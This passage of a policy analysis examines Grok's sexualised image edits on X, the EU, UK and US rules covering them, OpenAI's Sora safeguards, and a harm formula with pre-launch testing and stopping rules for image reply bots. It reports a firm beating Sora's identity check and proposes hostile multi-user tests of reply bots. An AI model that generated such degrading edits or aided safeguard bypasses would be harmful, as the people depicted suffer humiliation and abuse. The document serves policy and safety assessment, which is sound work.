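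Outsiders can also send test requests to a private tool, as journalists did with Grok in January. These tests can show how often the tool complies, but not how many other people make the same requests.

### What a public record leaves out

A public platform does not give outsiders a complete record. Bobek and colleagues had to exclude exchanges in which somebody had deleted the request or the reply. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed Grok's worst posts before they could collect them. Their dataset also contains only the posts' ID numbers, so other researchers have to download the text from X. This respects people who delete their posts, but it means the evidence of serious failures will shrink over time.

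Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not cover private use, later resharing or what happened to the victims. If somebody saves a picture from X and sends it to the target's school, the public record will still show only one post with a few dozen views.

Counts based on the visible feed can also overstate how many people were undressed without their consent. Adult content creators who had Grok undress their own pictures in early January accounted for a sizable part of that feed, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, and some of these creators were themselves AI-generated.

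X also controls how easily outsiders can see what Grok produces. On New Year's Day, esports.gg reported, it disabled the media tab on Grok's profile, which was the simplest way to browse the bot's pictures. Fontana and colleagues say that their method of collecting Grok's replies probably broke X's rules, so X could block it at any time. They used the method only after X refused their request for data in late 2025, and the refusal may have left them without a baseline from before the January restrictions.

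### Protecting targets can hide the remaining abuse

A platform can protect targets by moving an image tool from public replies into a private chat, but outsiders then lose most of their evidence. Suppose users of a public bot make 1,000 abusive pictures a month, and after the move they make 600 in private and post 90 of them. Outsiders can now find 91% fewer pictures, although people are making only 40% fewer.

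| | Public bot | Private chat |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive pictures made | 1,000 | 600 |
| Pictures that appear in public | 1,000 | 90 |
| Pictures that outsiders can't find | 0 | 510 |

Most targets would still be better off, because a picture that its maker never shows anyone does far less harm than one under a woman's own post. The makers of the 510 hidden pictures might still use them for blackmail or send them to somebody's classmates, so treating the 91% fall as a measure of how much abuse has stopped would be a mistake. X's first restriction in January made that mistake easy, because it limited public replies to subscribers while the standalone app stayed free.

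The conflict between protection and oversight is partly avoidable. A company that runs a private chat on its own servers can still record the requests. It could report how many requests for sexualised pictures of real people it received and how many it fulfilled. It could also let independent researchers check a sample, without exposing the pictures to the public or the target's acquaintances.

The main objection is that private chats contain sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers could therefore study only image requests, after the company has removed account names. They would need a random sample as well as the requests that the company's filter flagged, to find out what the filter misses. This would not work for models that people run on their own computers, because no company has a record of the output.

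If a company refuses to share anything, protecting the targets does conflict with studying the output, but protection should still come first. It would be hard to justify leaving fake nudes under women's posts so that researchers can count them.

### The most visible abuse may not be the worst

The abuse on X was unusually easy to count, which is one reason it attracted so much attention. A ranking of services by the number of publicly visible abusive pictures would put X at the top, while an undressing site whose customers kept every picture to themselves would score zero. A company could also improve its rank by hiding its output without reducing the abuse.

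Nobody has measured private misuse, so it would also be wrong to assume that it is worse than public misuse. Harm depends on what a picture shows, who sees it and how long it stays available, and public counts give only part of that information. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has made a fake intimate picture of them can cover both public and private tools, but they miss people who never found out.

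## What the law requires before a generative feature is added to a platform

Many rules on harmful content apply only once somebody publishes it, so a company that moves abusive output out of public view may escape much of the law. Lawmakers have begun to regulate making abusive pictures as well as publishing them. A reply bot does both in one step, and it is not always clear who is legally responsible for each.

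### Making a picture and publishing it

During the January wave, British law on intimate images did not yet make it a crime for a user to create a fake nude of his adult neighbour in a private chat and keep it to himself. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, explained in early February that sharing such a picture without consent, or threatening to, was already illegal, and that creating or requesting one would also be illegal from February 6.

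If a man had tagged Grok under a woman's photo in January, he might have argued that he had shared nothing, because Grok's account posted the picture. That argument does not work against the offence of requesting an image.

EU criminal law still depends more on publication. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating sexually explicit fakes and then making them accessible to the public, so it doesn't cover fakes that are never published. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* adds that the directive doesn't cover every kind of altered intimate image, although member states may go further.

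Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to remove it promptly. That makes sense when the platform only stores what other people write, but Yaşar (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act as AI governance* that content a platform generates itself does not fit comfortably into a law designed for third-party content. X could argue that Grok's account belongs to xAI and deserves the same treatment as any other user's, but this is harder to accept because xAI bought X in March 2025.

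### What the largest platforms must assess in the EU

The DSA places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has more than 94 million. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, from "related systems" and from the way people use them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
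- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, harm to public health or to minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

Platforms must assess these risks every year, and also before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and changing their algorithms. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

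Content can seriously harm a person's well-being without being illegal. The 200 mocking edits of one woman's marathon photo might all be lawful, but a platform planning a reply bot would still have reason to consider how they could affect her.

The DSA does not define a critical impact, but the editing feature of December 2025 very probably met the test, even without knowing how many pictures would follow. X could argue that it had no reason to expect such an impact, since Grok could already make pictures and there had been few undressing requests that May. But X could tell from those requests what people would ask for, and the new feature made such edits easier. MediaLaws also argues that non-consensual sexual imagery is one of the most predictable risks of generative AI.

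### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened formal proceedings over Grok on January 26, 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform, and whether X prepared an ad hoc risk report on those functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

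The second question should be much easier to answer than the first, because it is about whether X sent such a report. If X did not, the Commission would still have to show that the law required one, which depends on the meaning of "critical impact".

On the same day, the Commission extended a case against X, begun in December 2023, to cover the systems that recommend posts, including X's planned switch to a recommender based on Grok. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, according to the Commission's press release, reproduced by IT-Online.

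The Commission has not announced a decision on Grok, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, still treated the case as pending on December 3. Such cases are slow, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a provisional finding on scam advertisements in the proceedings it opened against Meta in April 2024. It announced that finding, also on December 3, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Meta can now reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

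The Meta case also suggests that the Commission expects an assessment to examine specific tactics. It criticized Meta, among other things, for not sufficiently examining those that scammers had used repeatedly. By that standard, X would have to consider the known tactic of replying to a woman's photo and asking Grok to remove her clothes, not just discuss harmful AI content in general.

### What X's own risk reports cover

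In its third annual risk report, published in August 2025, X (2025) states that all products go through safety checks before launch. It also says it has followed a process to identify features "likely to have a critical impact" on systemic risks, in line with Article 34. X therefore accepts that it must assess features in advance, and claims to do so.

X's report covers July 2024 to June 2025, a period that includes the launch of the reply bot in March and the undressing requests in May. In it, X lists posts, Community Notes, Spaces, Communities, X Live and its paid subscription as examples of features that people use on the platform, but leaves out Grok. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's first three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk.

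The omission is a problem for the reply bot, but it does not prove that X failed to assess the later editing feature, which X introduced six months after the reporting period ended. Any advance assessment of that feature would be in a separate ad hoc report, which is why the Commission's question about one is important.

In a study not yet published in full, Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the annual reports because its legal and technical links to X made it either part of X's service or a related system. She also objects that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" while calling it a "highly adversarial area". In her view, X put too few safeguards in place because it underestimated the risk.

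The argument is strongest for the public account and the private chat inside X. Yaşar, writing in January, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. The DSA doesn't define "related system", and its introduction tells platforms to consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to the risks. Users can open Grok from a tab in X and post its pictures directly. However, the DSA's examples are mainly systems that recommend posts or select advertisements, and it was not written with chatbots in mind.

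A later law supports including Grok. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its introduction states that when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the assessment starts with the duties in the DSA. The amendment came after the January wave, but the original 2024 AI Act already contained a similar passage.

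The dispute over whether Grok is a related system mostly affects what X has to fix. If it is not, X must still assess the risk that people will spread Grok's pictures on its platform, and it can respond by removing posts or limiting their reach. If it is, Yaşar argues, X's duties extend to the chatbot and the model behind it, so X would have to make sure that Grok refuses requests for those pictures.

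Vergnolle weakens her case slightly by writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, which includes images of children in swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal, though the risk was still far from low.

X's fourth report, from 2026, acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But X mostly describes the risk as coming from pictures that people make elsewhere and upload. This emphasis is strange because the report followed a wave of such pictures that Grok, X's best-known AI account, made and posted itself. Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with an AI tool that can miss passages with different wording, so X may say more about Grok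 than they found.

X does not appear to have said publicly whether Grok counts as a related system. In its April letter to the British parliament, X treated the model's safeguards as xAI's work, which suggests one possible defence. Even if xAI wrote the software, that is a poor reason to leave the risk out of X's assessment, because X decided to let the bot post in its users' threads.

### Britain's investigation and the standalone chatbot

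The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services of any size where users share content with one another to assess the risk of illegal content. They must do so again before making a significant change to the service's design or operation. Letting everyone edit strangers' photos through a public bot would seem to be a significant change in the ordinary sense of the words.

Ofcom opened a case on January 12 to determine whether X had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and whether it had protected users from both (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

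On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It had found that some accounts not confirmed as belonging to adults could still open pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the problem, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has made no finding on the duties it set aside and may return to them. The investigation into illegal content was still open, with another update due by the end of the year, and no decision is known.

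Outsiders may have little access to companies' assessments in the meantime. X publishes a yearly summary of its EU assessment, but British companies do not have to send theirs even to the regulator unless it formally requests them, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*.

The investigation concerns X, not Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it does not let users interact with one another, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally does not cover pictures the chatbot generates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. If they are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

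For this reason, Ofcom said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service was creating illegal images, but it was considering a narrower case about age checks for pornography. Age checks would stop children from using the app, but they would not stop an adult from using it to make an image of a female colleague undressed.

Ofcom said that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. The government was already reviewing how to regulate chatbots, but it is unclear whether the gap has since closed.

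British data protection law partly fills this gap. It can apply to a company that processes someone's photo even if the result stays private, and it requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. On February 3, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces this law, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful pictures of real people.

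### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council adopted these rules in July.

A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It can also break the ban by offering a general image tool if people can predictably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. An occasional failure in a well-protected model would therefore probably not break the ban.

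The ban also applies to an organisation that deliberately uses a tool to make such material. However, the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. National criminal law therefore covers a private user who makes a fake nude image of a neighbour.

Much of what happened on X in January would fall outside the ban. The ban covers pictures that show sexually explicit activity or intimate parts, including genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The regulation's introduction excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. The ban therefore allows an ordinary bikini edit of an adult, as well as an edit that removes a woman's headscarf. Most of the successful requests that Fontana and colleagues recorded in February and March asked for more revealing clothes, and many of the resulting pictures probably fell outside the ban.

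The ban may matter more for Grok's separate app and website, which could still produce full nudity in mid-January. Bouchaud warned then that the DSA did not cover them, so harmful functions could remain available there while regulators pressured X. The ban narrows that loophole because it applies to private apps as well as public accounts.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban on AI nudification began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, nearly four times the total Indicator gave for ten leading sites a year earlier, though the two lists may differ. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools from spreading.

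The ban has been in force for one day, so it is too early to judge, but there are reasons to expect problems. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Fines may also be small for small operators. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

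These weaknesses matter less for Grok on X, because the July regulation gives the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems embedded in very large platforms. A case would therefore not depend on whether Belgium had set up an authority.

### Removal duties and lawsuits in the United States

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, with its 48-hour removal rule, covers published pictures. It does not require a platform to assess an image tool before launch, and it does not help a target until there is a picture to report.

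Two states are using more general consumer protection laws to challenge how Musk's companies designed and promoted Grok. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits on November 23, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The defendants include SpaceX, X and xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

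Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. It cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" do not necessarily refer to someone underage. According to the lawsuit, limiting image tools to subscribers in January did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia also alleges that X misled the public about its new restrictions, because people could still make non-consensual sexualised pictures in the app and on the website.

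The states still have to prove these allegations, and both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports. SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, acts against their accounts and notifies the police. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such material.

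A consumer protection case can cover both private and public uses of Grok, because Virginia's complaint about misleading statements depends on what the app could still do. But that part of the case concerns false claims about safeguards, so a company that promised none would be harder to sue on the same grounds, even if its tool were just as dangerous.

### Private tools and public surfaces

The rules differ in whether they apply to what Grok publishes or to what it can make.

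| Rule | Grok's public replies on X | Grok's separate app | What the company must do before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Covered | Outside, unless it counts as a related system of X | Assess functions likely to have a critical impact |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered | Largely outside, apart from age checks for pornography | Reassess before a significant change |
| EU ban on undressing tools | Covered if the pictures are explicit enough | Covered on the same terms | Have reasonable safeguards in place |
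| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Covered after publication | Covered only if somebody publishes the picture | Nothing |

Rules based on publication leave private generation under-assessed, most clearly in Britain. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because pictures that stay private usually do less harm. But people can make a picture in the app and post it on X a minute later. If X assesses only what happens after the upload, and nobody has to assess the app, then nobody has to consider the whole process from making a picture to posting it.

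A weakness of the EU ban is that it applies the same basic test whether a company shows a generated image only to the requester or publishes it. Suppose two companies use the same model with the same filter, which occasionally lets a nude edit through. If one shows the picture only to the requester and the other publishes it under the target's photo and notifies her, the second company's failures are likely to do more harm.

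Regulators could still take some account of where a system's output appears. The ban refers to a system's "user-facing functionalities", and its introduction calls for safeguards that are reasonable for the specific system. Regulators could argue that a bot that publishes automatically needs a stricter filter, or a check before each picture appears. But this would help only with pictures explicit enough for the ban to apply.

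For less explicit edits, a target must rely mainly on the DSA's broader duties, which apply only to the largest platforms. A social network with 5 million users in the EU could add a bot that replies to women's photos with edits that put them in bikinis or give them pigs' snouts, and Article 34 would not require it to consider pile-ons first. If the network also operated in Britain, it would have to assess the risk of illegal content, but many mocking edits of adults are legal.

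## How to assess deployment surface, visibility and reply design before launch

EU law requires the largest platforms to assess risky new features before launch, but the platforms mostly choose their own method. AI developers test what their models produce, and online safety regulators study which platform features tend to lead to harm. Neither approach is enough for a reply bot, because the danger comes from how a particular model behaves in a particular kind of thread.

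### What existing assessments examine

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a framework broad enough to cover a reply bot, with three layers of safety evaluation. The capability layer covers what a system produces, including how well its filters work. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or see its outputs. The systemic layer covers effects on wider systems such as public debate, some of which appear only when many people use the product.

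In the case of the woman who posted a photo of herself finishing a marathon, a capability test would show whether the model will edit a pig's snout onto her face on request. A human interaction test would show how easily a stranger can do this under her post, and how she reacts. A systemic assessment would examine whether hundreds of people join in, and whether women then stop posting photos.

The team collected every evaluation of generative AI they knew of by October 2023 and found that most covered the capability layer and few covered the other two. Three-quarters tested only text, and none tested video. They also warned that harm can come from a combination of harmless parts. The caption "these smell bad" is innocent beside a photo of a skunk but may be harassment beside a photo of a group of people. A reply bot creates this kind of pairing every time it answers under somebody's picture.

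Later researchers describe a similar gap. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) criticises companies for basing release decisions on fixed benchmarks, which poorly predict how a product behaves in use. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most evaluations still test isolated prompts and answers without considering the user interface. As of August, audits of whole systems and organisations were still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

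Regulators start from the platform instead. Ofcom's Risk Profiles are tables that link features of a service to the kinds of illegal harm they can lead to, and British services must take them into account. This comes closer to assessing the deployment surface, but the tables can't show how often a given model will carry out an abusive request, and they don't cover mocking edits that break no law.

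The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators in the EU, lists generative AI built into large platforms among the factors that can increase risks to children. It also describes what platforms do to reduce risks but explicitly declines to call any of it good practice, so platforms have no officially approved example to copy. Platforms must eventually publish the assessments they make before launching new functions, so more examples may become available.

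| Assessment | What it examines | Does it cover the deployment surface? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model and its filters | No |
| Human interaction tests | People who use the system or see its outputs | Yes, but few exist |
| Systemic tests | Effects on groups and institutions | Yes, but mostly after launch |
| Ofcom's Risk Profiles | Features of a service | Yes, for illegal harms, without testing the model |

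### What OpenAI foresaw about Sora

A developer can describe a deployment surface carefully and still measure only the model. OpenAI did this when it launched Sora, a social app for AI-made videos, on September 30, 2025. In its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI named the use of people's likenesses without consent as a new risk. It also listed the places in the app where misuse could occur (videos, comments, profiles and messages) and set stricter limits for the public feed than for videos in general.

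The app's design reflected these concerns. Users who recorded themselves once to prove their identity could let others put them in videos, a feature OpenAI called cameos and later characters. They chose who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission, and could see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) also promised human moderators to deal with bullying. A video reached the feed only if its maker chose to share it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

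The published measurements were much narrower. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to produce harmful videos, made the videos with a version of the model that did not refuse, and tested whether its safety systems would block them. The systems blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and 95.1% of violent ones. OpenAI gave no rate for bullying, or for humiliation without sex or violence. Testers also probed the app's own safeguards, but the card gives no separate results for those tests.

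A block rate of 98.4% means 16 of every 1,000 such videos got through. Estimating the resulting harm also requires knowing how many people will try to make such videos and who will see them.

OpenAI tested the Sora app on its own staff for a week and reported that colleagues were making new friends. But a test among colleagues who know one another's names is a poor way to predict what hostile strangers will do. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reported that the app had a million downloads in under five days, even though the public launch was by invitation. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used public footage of executives and entertainers to get past the identity check within 24 hours, and succeeded with every person it tried.

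Some of the misuse did not need a false identity. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her likeness and found that a stranger had made a video in which she was pregnant. The rest of his profile was similar videos of other women, and she recognised them as fetish content. Willison (2025) doubts that any classifier could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes. An account called "JustineLover" posted sexualised clips of another woman whose likeness was available in the app. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that she checks how people use her likeness so that she can delete anything that goes too far. The controls worked for her, but they relied on her checking the videos herself.

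OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after families and an actors' union objected (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*). In the system card, OpenAI had promised to block public figures but had not mentioned people who had died.

Strict rules for Sora's feed also could not control what happened on other platforms. Accounts on X and TikTok were posting AI-made clips of women being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. The campaign group Ekō reports that the Sora app itself recommended violent and antisemitic videos to teenage accounts the group had set up.

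These reports don't show how common abuse was, and Sora doesn't seem to have had a wave like the one on X. Its permission system and private drafts may have helped, but its stronger filters and smaller audience may have too.

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 to save computing power and concentrate on other products, Axios reported, so the closure is not evidence either way. OpenAI also scheduled developers' access to the model to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional film-making tool, but no terms had been agreed. A tool for film studios would have a very different deployment surface from a social feed, so it would need a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

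### A formula for expected harm

OpenAI's block rates supply one of the three quantities an assessor needs. For one kind of misuse over a fixed period, the expected harm is:

H = N × c × h

N is the number of harmful requests, c is the compliance rate, and h is the average harm per output. The harm per output depends on how severe the output is, whether other people see it, and whether the target comes across it. A simple version is:

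h = s × (0.1 + 0.4p + 0.5q)

Here, s is severity from 0 to 1, p is the share of outputs seen by anyone besides the requester, and q is the share seen by the target. A picture of the highest severity scores 0.1 if only its maker sees it, and 1 if other people and the target see it too. These weights are invented, and an assessor should discuss them with people who have been targets. The formula ignores how many people see each picture, so it understates the harm of one that goes viral.

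The deployment surface can change every term except s, and it may change s too if requesters compete to shock an audience. Automatic publication raises p and a notification raises q, in addition to the effects on N and c described earlier.

Suppose a social network is choosing between a private chat and a reply bot for its new image model. Both would use the same model and filters. The table covers a month of sexualised edits of other people's photos, each with a severity of 1. The 15% is loosely based on the Telegram network described earlier. The other figures are made up for illustration.

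| | Private chat | Reply bot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (N) | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Compliance rate (c) | 5% | 10% |
| Pictures made | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share that others see (p) | 15% | 100% |
| Share that the target comes across (q) | 8% | 80% |
| Harm per picture (h) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected harm (H) | 100 | 1,800 |

The reply bot does 18 times as much harm because it gets twice as many requests and carries out twice the share of them, and each picture does 4.5 times as much damage. A capability test that used the same isolated prompts on both would show no difference.

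Since most of these numbers are guesses, it is more useful to see how far the result moves when they change.

| Changed assumption | Private chat | Reply bot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Shame cuts the bot's requests to 5,000 | 100 | 450 | 4.5 |
| A craze raises them to 200,000 | 100 | 18,000 | 180 |
| Better filters keep the bot's compliance rate at 5% | 100 | 900 | 9 |
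| The target comes across only 10% of the bot's pictures | 100 | 1,100 | 11 |
| Making a picture counts for 0.5, and each kind of exposure for 0.25 | 279 | 1,900 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 requests, 5% compliance and 10% contact together | 100 | 138 | 1.4 |

The reply bot does more harm than the private chat in every row, although only slightly more in the last. With the other starting values unchanged, publicity would have to deter about 89% of the private chat's requests before the bot did less harm. That much deterrence is possible on a network where people use their real names among colleagues, but unlikely on one where most abusers use pseudonyms.

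The number of requests matters most to the result because it is the hardest to predict. The bot's expected harm is forty times as high in the craze row as in the shame row. Even a very accurate measurement of the compliance rate would not reduce that uncertainty.

The marginal risk is lower than 1,800 if some users would have made their pictures with another tool. Suppose half of the 2,000 pictures would otherwise have come from private tools, with a harm of 0.2 each. The bot would still add 0.7 for each of those 1,000 pictures and 0.9 for each of the other 1,000, a total of 1,600. Most of the harm in this example comes from publishing the picture and showing it to the target, so the existence of other tools is a weak excuse.

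The formula adds pictures together, so it gives the same result whether 2,000 women each appear in one picture or ten women each appear in 200. To fill this serious gap, an assessor needs a separate count for each target.

### Describing the surface and the people it affects

The assessment can start with a plain description of what happens after someone types a request. The developer should record whose photo the model can use, who can see the request and the output, whether the requester sees the output first, and whom the platform notifies. The description should also cover how an output can leave the platform, since many people saw Sora's videos on TikTok or X. A product with both a private chat and a reply bot needs a separate description for each.

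The developer then lists the people who may be hurt without ever using the product. For a reply bot that edits photos, the list would include:

- the person who posted the photo
- other people in it, who may not know that it is online
- people who look like a face the model has invented, or share a name with somebody in the news
- children, and the families of people who have died

The developer should ask some of these people what would hurt them and which controls they would use. The introduction to the DSA encourages the largest platforms to test their assumptions with the groups most affected. OpenAI's testers might have asked more about fetish videos without nudity if women with large online followings had helped plan the tests.

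### Testing whole threads with several hostile users

A more realistic test would use a closed copy of the platform, photos of consenting adults and perhaps 40 testers, because a single tester typing prompts can't reproduce a thread. The testers would try to get the bot to publish a degrading picture of the person in a photo. Some would work alone, while others would build on one another's edits or fill the thread with hostile comments before anyone tagged the bot. The same testers would also try this in the private chat, so that the developer could compare how often the bot complied on each surface.

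The developer could also use this testing to measure copying, by showing only half of the testers the requests that had worked for others. If those testers succeeded much sooner, visible successes would be making the filter easier to beat. Weidinger and colleagues point out that hostile testing can measure how much friction a person meets as well as what the model produces, so the developer should record how much time and how many attempts each tester needed.

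Paid testers can't show how many members of the public will want to make degrading pictures, and their tests can miss a low failure rate. If none of 300 hostile threads produced a degrading picture, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 20,000 harmful requests a month would produce about 200 pictures.

For every test, the developer should report the share of requests the bot refused, the number of degrading pictures per target, and the number of different people who took part. The refusal rate alone can make a bot look safer than it is, because a bot that refuses 95% of requests still produces ten degrading pictures of one person if 200 people each ask for an edit of the same photo.

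### Launching in stages, with stopping rules

A staged launch can show how many people make harmful requests, but only if people who see those requests can copy them. If a platform gives a reply bot to a random 1% of users, nearly everyone who sees an abusive request will be unable to copy it, so the trial will miss almost all imitation. It is better to open the bot to everyone in a few separate communities, such as small countries whose users mostly talk to one another. Meta's test of its bot on Threads in five countries roughly follows this pattern. Using several communities also gives the developer several chances to see a craze start, as in the music experiment that launched the same songs eight times.

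Small trials may miss a craze that spreads only among a larger number of users, so monitoring has to continue after the full launch. The company should also decide before launch what would make it suspend the feature. Otherwise, it will face that decision when traffic is at a record high and it has a strong reason to delay. OpenAI promised to keep learning from Sora's use and to adjust its safeguards, but it did not state in its system card or launch posts what level of abuse would make it pause the app.

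Stopping rules for an image bot might be:

- Pause all edits of people if the daily number of requests reaches three times the forecast.
- Pause them if more than 1% of a daily random sample of published pictures sexualise or degrade a real person.
- Stop editing a photo once 20 different people have asked for changes to it in a day.
- Give one named employee, who is not responsible for growth, the power to pause the bot without anyone else's approval.

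The numbers are examples, and each company would have to set its own. But even crude rules would have detected the surge in sexualised images on X. Grok's daily image output rose about fourteenfold from December 31, so a rule that triggered a review when output tripled would almost certainly have triggered one within the first few days. High volume alone could mean that people liked the feature, but a reviewer who looked at 100 random images would probably have found 40 to 65 sexualised ones. X introduced its first restriction on January 9, eleven days after the editing feature appeared.

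### Comparing the design choices

If testing reveals a problem, the company then has to change the product. Five changes would directly affect how people use a reply bot, though the evidence for each is limited.

| Design choice | What it acts on | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preview | Second thoughts before publication | Twitter's prompt led users to drop or soften about one in six offensive replies that triggered it | Does not stop people who are determined to publish |
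| Permission from the photo's owner | Edits of strangers | Sora's likeness controls, which nobody tested against an alternative | Saved copies and false identities |
| Limit per target | Pile-ons | None from a live platform | Misses targets with only one or two abusers |
| Delay | Impulsive requests and rapid copying | No direct test | Slows useful answers |
| Paywall | Casual requesters | Image numbers fell after X's paywall | Leaves abusers who pay |

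Requiring permission looks the most promising for photo edits, because it works even when the requester has no qualms. A platform could let the bot edit a person's photos only if the account that posted them has allowed it, and keep that setting off by default. In the worked example, suppose 90% of targets leave it off and one in five blocked requesters gets around it with a saved copy. Harmful requests that reach the model fall from 20,000 to 5,600, and expected harm falls from 1,800 to 504. A private preview that stops one picture in six from being published reduces harm only to about 1,533. The one in five is a guess, but permission would still do slightly better than the preview if four in five got around the setting.

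How well permission protects people depends on its details. Sora began with a recorded identity check and did not let users upload photorealistic images of people. By March 2026, users could upload photos of friends and family after declaring that everyone shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but the declaration is weak protection because it relies on the honesty of the person who might be planning the abuse. Notopoulos's experience shows that permission to appear in strangers' videos is not consent to everything they might make. A good default would let people approve particular friends and see each picture before publication. The account that posts a photo may belong to an ex-partner of the person in it, so permission can't replace a filter.

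A preview is still worth having because it barely inconveniences legitimate users and would give the platform time to check the finished picture against the whole thread. Fontana and colleagues recommend this kind of check before publication, along with ways to recognise repeated attacks on the same person.

A delay would give the platform the same time and might slow a craze, since other people would not immediately see when a request had worked. But it would frustrate everyone, and a fixed ten-minute wait has no clear advantage over a check that takes ten seconds. A delay makes more sense as an emergency measure when requests suddenly rise.

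A paywall is the weakest protection on its own. The fall in images on X may have had causes other than the paywall, and paying Grok users were still making NSII weeks later. The company also earns money from the users who remain. However, billing details make bans harder to evade.

A developer could also apply a stricter standard to public outputs than to private ones, as Sora's separate rules for its feed suggest. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the company blocked the worst material when somebody tried to make it and could also remove bullying and criticism of people's appearance from the feed. A reply bot could refuse to post the pig's snout picture under a stranger's photo while the private chat still made it. The stranger would be better off, although the requester could still post the picture by hand.

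### Do good safeguards make the surface irrelevant?

This assessment matters much less if the model refuses abusive requests. With a compliance rate of zero, expected harm is zero on any surface, and Google's image bot on X seems to have avoided a comparable wave of misuse largely because of its safeguards. In the worked example, a reply bot with a compliance rate of 0.1% would have an expected harm of 18, well below the private chat's 100. A developer with a badly protected model should therefore fix the model before worrying about notifications.

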